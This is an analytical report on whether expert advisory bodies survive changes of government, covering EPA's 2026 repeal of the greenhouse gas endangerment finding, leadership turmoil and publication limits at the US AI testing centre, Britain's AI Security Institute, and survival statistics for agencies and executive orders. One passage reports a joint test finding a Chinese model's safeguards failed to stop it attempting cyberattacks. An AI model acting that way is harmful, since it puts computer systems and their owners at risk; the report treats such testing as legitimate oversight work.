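EPA finalised the repeal on 12 February 2026 and published it on 18 February, and it took effect on 20 April. The repeal ended the finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars, trucks and their engines. Before deciding, the agency held four days of hearings and received about 572,000 written comments.

The official text, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), rests on three main arguments, and the agency says that each is enough by itself:

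- **The meaning of the statute.** "Air pollution" in section 202(a) means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, so it does not cover global warming. EPA also had no power to issue the finding separately from the standards, or to assess the danger from worldwide emissions and the contribution from American vehicles as separate questions.
- **Major questions.** How the country responds to climate change is for Congress to decide, and Congress never clearly gave EPA that decision.
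- **Futility.** Even if all American vehicles stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the world would be only about 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than it would otherwise be, and the sea about 1.4 centimetres lower.

EPA compares the 0.037°C with the 0.14°C variation in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025. The comparison shows that the effect would be hard to detect, but the effect could still be harmful because small additions to warming accumulate across many sources and countries. The 2009 finding had already answered a version of this objection. EPA's stronger argument is that Congress would not have imposed such expensive rules for so small a result.

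The cost estimates are disputed. EPA says the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion, but its analysis of four scenarios produced results ranging from a net benefit of $920 billion to a net cost of $180 billion through 2055. That analysis put no value on damage to health or the climate. In 2024, under Biden, the agency included those effects and estimated that the latest standards would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion over the same period.

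The repeal does not depend on any new judgement about climate science. Zeldin had proposed one as an alternative basis, but the final rule omits it, although he still expresses concerns there about the 2009 analysis. EPA states in a footnote that it did not rely on the Climate Working Group's report "for any aspect of this final action", because its legal argument did not require it to settle the scientific questions and because commenters had raised concerns about the report. The lawsuit may therefore have helped to keep the report out of the final rule, but EPA already had a good reason to avoid it, because the National Academies would have been a formidable opponent in court. The futility argument resembles the group's claim about American emission cuts, though EPA supported it with its own modelling.

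The legal argument could also last longer than a scientific one. If Zeldin had found that greenhouse gases were not dangerous, the next administrator could have reversed that. But if the Supreme Court decides that section 202(a) does not cover global warming, no future administrator could restore the finding under that section unless Congress passed a new law.

### The case in the D.C. Circuit

Opponents began suing on 18 February, the day the rule was published. In March, Massachusetts, California, New York and 19 other states joined them, along with several large cities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA*. Their best precedent is the earlier *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the same act. EPA replies that the ruling never required it to regulate them.

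The court has moved slowly. On 22 April it set deadlines for preliminary motions and declined to schedule the main written arguments until it had dealt with those motions. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a Watts Up With That? blog post that supports the repeal, reports that there was still no schedule by mid-August. Francis Menton, another supporter, suspects that the judges want to keep the case open until January 2029, when a Democratic president could take office (*Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). He offers no direct evidence of this, and the delay also helps the administration because the repeal stays in force in the meantime. On 5 October 2026 a panel of the court refused a request from young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026).

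Power plants come under a different section of the Clean Air Act, so their greenhouse gas limits did not end automatically with the 2009 finding. EPA repealed Biden's limits separately. A group of mostly Democratic states and cities led by New York challenged that decision on 1 October (Setty (2026), in *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*).

### What each legal form secured

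The 1990 act required the government to produce climate reports. That requirement forced one reluctant administration to produce one, and a second administration published findings that its president rejected. But the act let the government choose the authors, so a third administration could dismiss them without immediately breaking the law.

The finding required the government to regulate for just over 16 years, including all of Trump's first term. It had much more effect than the reports because the Clean Air Act made a scientific judgement trigger a legal duty. That duty also gave opponents a much stronger reason to remove the finding, and they could do so without changing the statute or winning the scientific argument.

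The rules for making and repealing regulations delayed the repeal of EPA's endangerment finding. Trump ordered a review of the finding on 20 January 2025, and the repeal took effect 15 months later, after EPA had published a proposal, heard objections and given its reasons. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the same day he ordered the review, since that required only his signature.

The advisory committee law made it possible to obtain the working group's records, but only after EPA had used the group's report. The sixth assessment relied on volunteers, who had no legal claim to their roles and no protection when the email dismissing them came.

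## AI risk researchers in the American and British institutes since 2023

President Biden directed the Commerce Department to found an AI Safety Institute, partly to carry out several new duties that his executive order on AI gave the department. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute continued testing AI models under his administration, which has renamed it twice. Three different people led it between April and July 2026. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute within weeks of the American one. The British institute has also been through a change of governing party, with much less disruption and a far larger budget.

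### The American institute under Biden

The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute tests frontier models, the most capable that companies have built, for dangerous abilities such as carrying out a cyberattack. It cannot require companies to submit models, so it relies on voluntary agreements.

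The Commerce Department announced Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute in February 2024. In April the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. According to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on making the models safer. He had led a team at OpenAI working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems acting in human interests, and started a project to test companies' models independently.

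In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously, would damage the institute's reputation for objectivity. Christiano had written in 2023 that there was about a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI.

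The worry was reasonable, because a tester who expects danger may design tests that find it. But other laboratories can repeat a test of whether a model can break into a computer, and they would probably detect a tester's bias. The Trump administration kept him, although it had no obvious reason to favour a Biden appointee with these opinions. This is modest evidence that his work was useful to people who did not share his fears.

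### The change of president in 2025

Biden's order had required companies that trained the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. This requirement was the strongest federal measure on frontier models and lasted less than 15 months. Kelly left in February 2025, after about a year as director.

In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* still assigned the centre to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for national security risks, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Christiano's job description in 2024 had also emphasised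 national security.

The new tasks included assessing Chinese models for hidden security flaws and foreign influence, and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

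The centre's work in the first year supports what he said. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested models before their release. In September 2025 the renamed centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026, according to NIST, it agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI systems. NIST also published papers on the statistics of AI testing and on monitoring models after release, so the institute's methods continued to develop.

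A year after the change of president, the American body still existed and had kept most of its functions. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same limit as in 2024. Voluntary testing continued, but compulsory reporting had ended.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026, fourteen months after Kelly left, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. He held the post for only four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal fight with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

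The department described the episode more mildly. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department had "decided to move in a different direction". Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected someone else. Her account and the Post's differ on whether he had started the job, but the official gave no reason that would contradict the one the Post reported.

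Some of PSAC's members opposed the president's programmes, but nobody has reported that Burns did the same. The White House had quarrelled with his former employer, and he suffered for the association. This is a particular difficulty in AI, because only a few companies build frontier models and many of the people who understand them best have worked for one. A president who rules out one company's former staff loses a good part of the field. Mitchell noted that in the same week the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government secrets, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model.

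Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official then claimed everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. The Commerce Department had not mentioned this in April, when it announced Fall as the "next Director". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that the White House had reportedly forced Fall out too. This remains uncertain, because NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason for his departure.

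Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. He had been an engineering dean at Purdue University until he took over NIST, an appointment that NIST (2026) announced two weeks before Fall resigned. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Raman was still doing both jobs on 8 November.

| Person | Post | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | US director | February 2024 to February 2025 | 12 |
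| Paul Christiano | US head of AI safety, later described as senior adviser | April 2024 to at least September 2026 | 29 or more |
| Collin Burns | US director | April 2026 | Less than 1 (four days) |
| Chris Fall | US director | April to July 2026 | 3 |
| Arvind Raman | US acting director | July to at least November 2026 | 3 or more |
| Jade Leung | UK technical leader | October 2023 to at least mid-2026 | About 32 or more |
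| Former GCHQ official | UK interim director | September 2025 to at least mid-2026 | 9 or more |

Christiano has lasted longer than any of the American directors. He passes the first test because he was still at the centre well over a year after the change of party.

His role has narrowed, though. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, appointed him to its board. He joined the committee that supervises safety across the company and became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said he had served as a senior technical adviser at the centre. According to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine news report, he planned to keep advising the government but to withdraw from model evaluations and from matters involving OpenAI.

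Raimondo had hired Christiano to run model evaluations, so he would be giving up the main part of his original job. Withdrawing is the right way to handle the conflict of interest, but it deprives a small centre of one of its most experienced testers. He may still have gained influence over safety by moving, because the OpenAI committee can stop the company from releasing a model, which the centre has never been able to do. Christiano said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it acted.

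### The limits on publication

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the centre publish its research as far as possible (Budd 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on the centre's results, and that its public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

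The halt was only partial. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. In July the centre and the British institute published a joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. That autumn the centre also issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

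Even the centre's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered whether the models repeated Chinese government propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study this and publish the results where appropriate. In August, Khanna (2026) complained about the omission and asked Lutnick to explain it by 1 September.

All the model assessments known to have been published since the halt concern Chinese systems. Keeping the results on American models secret is defensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But secrecy also spares American companies embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more. Nixon could ignore PSAC's secret reports on missile defence. If the centre can report on American models only in private, its influence will likewise depend almost entirely on whether officials want to listen.

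### Reporting to the White House

Officials have not always listened to the centre. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds, then lifted the block nearly three weeks later. The centre seems to have tested one of the models a few days before the block, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, business leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. In July the White House left the centre out of a new programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department was in it.

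By November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to two unnamed former officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

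The case for closeness to the White House is better than it may seem. The centre's distance did not protect Burns or keep its reports public, and it left Fall with only a marginal role in the most important decision of his tenure. PSAC gained much of its influence by moving into the White House. A tester who can tell the president's staff directly that a model is dangerous may be able to stop its release.

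But PSAC mainly advised the president, while a testing centre also has to convince companies, Congress and other governments that its results are honest. They will have less reason to believe a favourable result if the White House saw it first and could have changed it. The hope for money is also speculative, since Congress sets the centre's budget and an informal arrangement gives the centre no claim on White House funds. If the arrangement is as informal as the two officials described, there may also be no written rule about who can edit a finding.

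By November the centre had a second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which reflects the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same six tasks as Lutnick's 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre has no legal duties of its own, so there were none to change.

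### The voluntary framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a new system for testing advanced models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly rules out using the system to require a licence or permission for new models.

This is a striking return to testing by a president who had revoked his predecessor's order on his first day in office. It keeps the principle that the government should examine powerful models before most people can use them. It also supports the view that the policy never depended on the people who first advised it. Public accounts credit the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director with reviving the order after Trump withdrew it at the last minute. These officials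 took up the cause as models became much better at cyberattacks. The earlier testing may have made the framework easier to set up, but there is no good evidence that Kelly or Christiano persuaded anyone.

The order also gives the most important work to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop secret tests of what models can do in a cyberattack and decide which models the framework covers. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The NSA knows more about hacking than NIST, so this division makes some sense, but it makes the Commerce centre's role less certain. Transformer reports, though, that the centre is expected to play a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards.

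Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the order a mistake. He thought it laid the groundwork for a licensing system and objected strongly to keeping the details secret, as quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The deadline for setting up the review process passed in late July. Democratic senators then asked the White House to explain how it was assessing models and limiting access to them (MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026)).

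### Bills to put the centre into law

The centre has no founding statute, so the administration could close it without a vote in Congress. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

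An authorisation is only a limit on what Congress may later provide, so the centre could still receive less. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. A House rule also stopped the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling that the spending committee had set.

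The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members want it in another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and its officials may not welcome a finding that a profitable product is dangerous. The Energy Department is one candidate because it has supercomputers and national security experience.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more ambitious plan in their draft Great American AI Act. It would have authorised $100 million a year and had the centre license private auditors. Every frontier company would have had to hire one. In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Many Democrats opposed the block, and some senior Republicans thought it was too narrow.

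The two members later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter rules, but its text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Other bills would rely on different agencies. On 10 November the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced one that would make companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for 30 days before release, or up to 60 if the review were extended. Companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Congress could therefore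 strengthen government oversight of AI while leaving the Commerce centre as weak as it is now.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and they lapse when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus that intends to write bills.

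The centre's staff work for the executive branch and Trump remains president, so the new majority does not change which administration they serve. It could still bring them more money and force officials to explain the halt in publication. The majority is well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, so a bill would probably have to be acceptable to Trump. A modest bill might be, given the unanimous committee vote under a Republican chairman. Obernolte will be in the minority, but his bill had support from both parties.

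A statute would make the centre harder to close and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. It might not have saved Burns, and it would guarantee publication only if Congress wrote that into the text. The climate act of 1990, by comparison, gave the courts a deadline to enforce. A requirement that the centre publish an unclassified summary of each test within a fixed time would likewise be easier to enforce than a general instruction to do research.

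### Britain's taskforce and its researchers

Britain's institute began as a taskforce. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government gave it an initial £100 million and chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth was a technology investor who had warned about the race to build very powerful AI. Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, became research director, and David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who also feared an AI catastrophe, helped set up the research programme. The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Christiano, who had not yet joined the American government.

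Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when he hosted an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park. By then it had begun to hire people from companies whose models it would test. Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023 and later became its chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was directing the institute's research by spring 2024.

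Leung and Irving were both still in post a year after the Labour Party won the general election of July 2024, so they pass the first test. By mid-2026 Leung was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave her the kind of access that Fall had lacked. The institute's director did change in September 2025, when a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, took over on an interim basis. There is no sign that ministers had fallen out with the previous director over the institute's findings.

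In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it later revived. Since Labour was willing to drop projects it had inherited, it probably kept the institute by choice and not just out of inertia.

In February 2025 Labour renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with freedom of speech. Critics thought Britain was trying to please the Trump administration, which disliked the word "safety". Hogarth replied that the institute had focused on security from the start. The American institute got a similar new name four months later, but the British institute's later history was very different.

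### Money, access and the missing statute

Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that of the American centre, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The figures are closer than they look. Transformer estimates the American budget at about $15 million this year, because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan to the $10 million from Congress. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million. Multiplying each budget by its ratio gives:

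6 × $15 million = $90 million

8 × $10 million = $80 million

Both estimates therefore imply a budget of roughly $80 to $90 million a year for the British institute, which also has more than three times as many staff as the American one.

The British institute also seems to get more out of its access to companies than the American centre does. In safety documents published in 2026, OpenAI (for GPT-5.6) and Anthropic (for Mythos and Fable) each listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that the American centre had found, according to Transformer. The American centre may have found some and reported them in secret, so the comparison is better evidence of public influence than of technical skill. The British institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and contributes evidence to regulators.

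The British institute has no regulatory powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no basis in law, so a future minister could close it or merge it with another body without asking Parliament. Voluntary testing has survived the change of government. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers later said they would put the institute into law, but Parliament had passed neither measure by late 2026.

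### Why Britain has had more continuity

Britain's civil service partly explains the institute's stability. Most senior officials in British departments are permanent and serve whichever party wins, so a new government does not expect to replace the head of a testing institute. In Washington, the person in the same job can change with each administration, or several times within one, as happened in 2026. The institute's legal design does not explain the difference, because it is legally about as easy to close as the American centre.

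The money probably helped too. A well-paid team with plenty of computing power is easier to recruit and keep, and the companies have more reason to cooperate with testers who find real faults. But a large budget partly results from political support, and a hostile government could cut it in a year.

Agreement between the parties is the more convincing explanation. Sunak wanted Britain to be a centre for AI safety, and Labour criticised him mainly for relying on voluntary promises, so the new government had no reason to treat the institute's researchers as opponents. In the United States, Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI order, and Sacks and other allies saw much of the concern about AI risk as an excuse for regulation. Even so, the American institute kept its main functions through its first year under Trump. Its worst troubles began in the second year, after the administration quarrelled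 with Anthropic and models appeared that could carry out serious cyberattacks.

British ministers have also had less at stake in the results. Most of the companies whose models the institute tests have their headquarters in the United States, and the American government decided whether to restrict Mythos and Fable. A damaging British report might annoy OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does not force the prime minister to choose between heeding a warning and protecting a major national industry. Ministers would have more at stake if Parliament gave the institute the power to block a release, or if a company threatened to withdraw its voluntary access.

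The British institute has faced only one change of party, and the incoming party liked it. Its researchers have had no known open break with a prime minister. PSAC also came through its first change of party easily, in 1961, but Nixon closed it 12 years later. Britain's next general election is due by August 2029, and the government that wins it could close the institute without passing a law.

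## How often advisory bodies and their policies survive

Ten expert bodies, from the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) to Britain's AI Security Institute, have between them faced 34 changes of party in the branch that appointed their experts. In 31 of those cases (91 per cent), the body still existed a year later. That rate seems far too high for a list that includes PSAC and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

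| Body | Party changes | Body a year later | Experts | Measure it advised | What ended the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC, 1957–1973 | 1961, 1969 | 2 of 2 | Most members stayed; the science advisers left | Limited Test Ban Treaty: in force | Nixon, 1973 |
| Outside committee under the 1976 act | 1977 | 1 of 1 | Not scored | Not scored | Carter, 1978 |
| White House science office (OSTP), since 1976 | 1977, 1981, 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021, 2025 | 8 of 8 | No director stayed | Biden's AI order: Trump revoked it, 2025 | Still exists |
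| President's council (PCAST), since 1990 | 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021, 2025 | 5 of 6 | Each president chose his own members | Not scored | Still exists, after a gap from 2017 to 2019 |
| OTA, 1972–1995 | 1981, 1987, 1995 | 2 of 3 | The director stayed twice and lost his post in 1995 | Polygraph act of 1988: in force | Congress, 1995 |
| NASA's Goddard Institute under James Hansen, 1981–2013 | 1993, 2001, 2009 | 3 of 3 | Hansen stayed each time | Carbon price: Congress never adopted it | Still exists |
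| US Global Change Research Program, since 1990 | 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021, 2025 | 5 of 6 | The assessment's authors lost their roles in 2025 | Endangerment finding: EPA repealed it, 2026 | Still exists, much reduced |
| EPA's two main science boards | 2017, 2021, 2025 | 3 of 3 | EPA barred grant holders in 2017 and dismissed all members in 2021 and 2025 | Not scored | Still exist |
| US AI testing centre, since 2023 | 2025 | 1 of 1 | The director left; Paul Christiano stayed | Compulsory test reports: Trump revoked them, 2025 | Still exists |
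| UK AI Security Institute, since 2023 | 2024 | 1 of 1 | Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving stayed | Voluntary testing: continues | Still exists |

The three failures are PCAST in 2017, the OTA in 1995 and the climate research programme in 2025. The climate programme kept its name but lost its authors, contractor and website.

The result depends heavily on how long a body must last to count as surviving. Nixon took office in 1969 and abolished PSAC four years later, so under a one-year test the committee survived the president who closed it. The 1976 committee also passes, because Carter abolished it about 13 months into his term. If closure by the incoming president counts as failure no matter when it happens, the score falls to 29 of 34, or 85 per cent. The one-year test also counts policies as surviving when they are repealed later. The endangerment finding passes because it was still in force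 in January 2026, a year after Trump returned to office, although EPA's repeal took effect in April.

The survival rate is still lower when counted by body instead of by party change, because only seven of the ten bodies still exist. OSTP accounts for eight of the 34 party changes but counts as only one body.

How often advisory bodies survive a political shift also depends on what counts as one. PSAC survived every change of party. If only open breaks between the experts and the leader they served count, there are three clear cases: Hansen's two quarrels with the White House and PSAC's quarrel with Nixon. Hansen kept his job and his institute both times, while every member of PSAC lost their seat.

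The experts kept their posts less often than their advisory bodies survived. Those who stayed were mostly career officials, technical staff, or part-time members whose terms had not run out. The policy column contains five separate measures that a government adopted, counting once the revoked executive order listed for both OSTP and the AI testing centre. Three of the five are still in force. This column is the least reliable because the result depends on which measure is chosen for each body. PSAC's policy counts as surviving because the column uses the test ban treaty. It would count as ended if the column used the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which some PSAC members helped bring about and which ended in 2002.

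### Why the tally is not a frequency

The ten bodies are a small sample, and they are not independent of one another. The 34 party changes come from just 13 elections. Trump's victory in 2024 accounts for five of those changes, and whatever made his administration hostile to the experts it inherited affected all five bodies at once. Nine of the ten bodies are American, so the list provides very little evidence about countries where senior officials normally stay when the government changes.

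The starting dates are also arbitrary. EPA's science boards date from the 1970s, and counting from then would add four more party changes, all of which the boards survived.

The most serious problem is that the list consists of well-known cases, which include too many dramatic endings. Historians have written at length about PSAC and the OTA partly because politicians closed them. An advisory committee that meets for 30 years and quietly renews its charter attracts no such attention.

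JASON, a less famous group, came close to joining them. Its members, mostly university scientists, have done studies for the US government since 1960, many of them classified. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped the group after it refused to admit members DARPA had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over the contract. The Pentagon ended that contract too in 2019, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons took over as sponsor. JASON chooses its own members and works for several agencies, so a dissatisfied sponsor can stop paying but cannot dismiss its members.

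If JASON's two ruptures count as open breaks, the advisory bodies' record in such disputes improves from two out of three to four out of five. Adding one case changes the record so much that it is of little use for prediction.

The Republican majority that closed the OTA in 1995 also tried to close three science agencies in the Interior Department, but only the OTA is regularly cited as a warning to experts. A fairer comparison would start with all four. Republicans promised to abolish the three agencies in 1994 and won control of Congress that November. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports what happened to each. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Geological Survey, which dates from 1879, survived.

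### Two counts of government agencies

Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by counting whole populations of government bodies. The two best-known counts leave opposite impressions.

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, compared the organisations inside the US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of about 175 organisations in 1923, 27 (15 per cent) had disappeared by 1973. Lewis quotes a lower proportion, 27 of 421. However, about 246 of the 421 were founded after 1923 and were listed only because they still existed in 1973, so they could not have counted as deaths.

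Lewis tracked, from their creation, all agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 that appeared in the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, which also lists agencies the government has terminated since 1933. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

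In Lewis's data, 251 agencies ended over a total of 6,550 agency-years, an average of 3.8 per cent a year. At that rate, half of a group of new agencies would be gone in about 18 years. Kaufman found that 15 per cent ended over 50 years, or roughly 0.3 per cent a year, less than a tenth of the rate in Lewis's data.

Most of the gap comes from the design of the two studies. Kaufman took two snapshots 50 years apart, so he missed any organisation that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973, such as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent money to businesses from 1932. After a lending scandal in the early 1950s, Republicans called it an "influence racket" and wanted it abolished, and it was gone within a few years. Kaufman would have missed it anyway, because he looked only at organisations inside departments, and independent ones may be easier to close. His 1923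 group had also already survived until that year, whereas Lewis's sample includes the first few years of every agency's life.

The two men may also have been counting somewhat different things. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff went on doing some of the same work elsewhere. The Wilson Quarterly mentions the Council on Economic Policy, which another board absorbed a year after its creation in 1973. Someone who asked only whether the government still did the work would count fewer deaths. But Lewis did not count a change of name alone, so the Trump administration's two renamings of the AI testing centre would not have counted as a death.

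For advisers, Lewis's rate is probably the better starting point, because expert bodies tend to be young and small, and politicians often want to close them soon after they open. But he left out purely advisory bodies and research institutions, so PSAC and PCAST would not have qualified. His data include the OTA, which is odd, since it worked for Congress and his definition of an agency excludes Congress.

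### What political turnover adds

Lewis also estimated which circumstances make an agency more likely to end. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the hazard rate, the chance that an agency that has survived so far will end in the coming year. A circumstance with coefficient β multiplies the hazard rate by e^β.

When the president belonged to a different party from the one in office at the agency's birth, the coefficient was 0.52, so the hazard was e^0.52, or about 1.7 times, as high. Agencies that Congress had created by law had a coefficient of −0.73, which is a multiplier of about 0.48. In Lewis's model the two effects multiply:

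1.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.81

A statutory agency under a president of the opposing party was therefore slightly safer than a non-statutory agency under a friendly president. This is the best general evidence that founding a body by law is worthwhile. The history of the White House science offices is consistent with it, since OSTP has outlasted eight changes of party and the offices it replaced did not last two decades. The comparison does not prove that the statute itself protects an agency, because Congress may pass laws for the agencies that already have the most support.

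The hazard was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Agencies fared worst when they were created while one party controlled both and later faced the other party in control of both. Lewis estimates that this combination raised the hazard by 236 per cent, more than tripling it. Such agencies were about 20 per cent less likely to survive ten years. A new majority in the House made little difference unless the White House changed hands too. The OTA is an exception, since Republicans closed it under a Democratic president, but it belonged to Congress and the president only had to sign the spending bill.

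For these figures Lewis measured opposition by party alone. An agency counted as facing an unfriendly president even if that president was happy with it, so real hostility probably has a larger average effect than the figures show. Lewis also ran the model with politicians' ideology scores instead of party labels. The hazard was 46 per cent higher when the ideological gap between the founding president and the current one was large (one standard deviation above the average) than when it was small (one standard deviation below).

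### How long the measures last

Advisers' recommendations often become executive orders, because a president can issue one without Congress. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) applied the same kind of survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013. She argued that how long an order lasts depends on the political conditions when it is signed and those that later presidents face. She expected presidents to be more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagreed with.

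Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended her data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. Of these, 74 per cent had never been formally revoked. On average, an order had an 11 per cent chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. That difference is large relative to the average, but most inherited orders still stayed in place. Presidents also revoked more orders from their own party than from the other one, and 29 per cent of revoked orders were revoked by the president who had signed them.

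Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* found an even smaller effect of party. Presidents reversed an annual average of 7.8 per cent of orders after a change of party and 7.1 per cent after a transition within one party, probably because most executive orders are routine and incoming presidents don't object to them.

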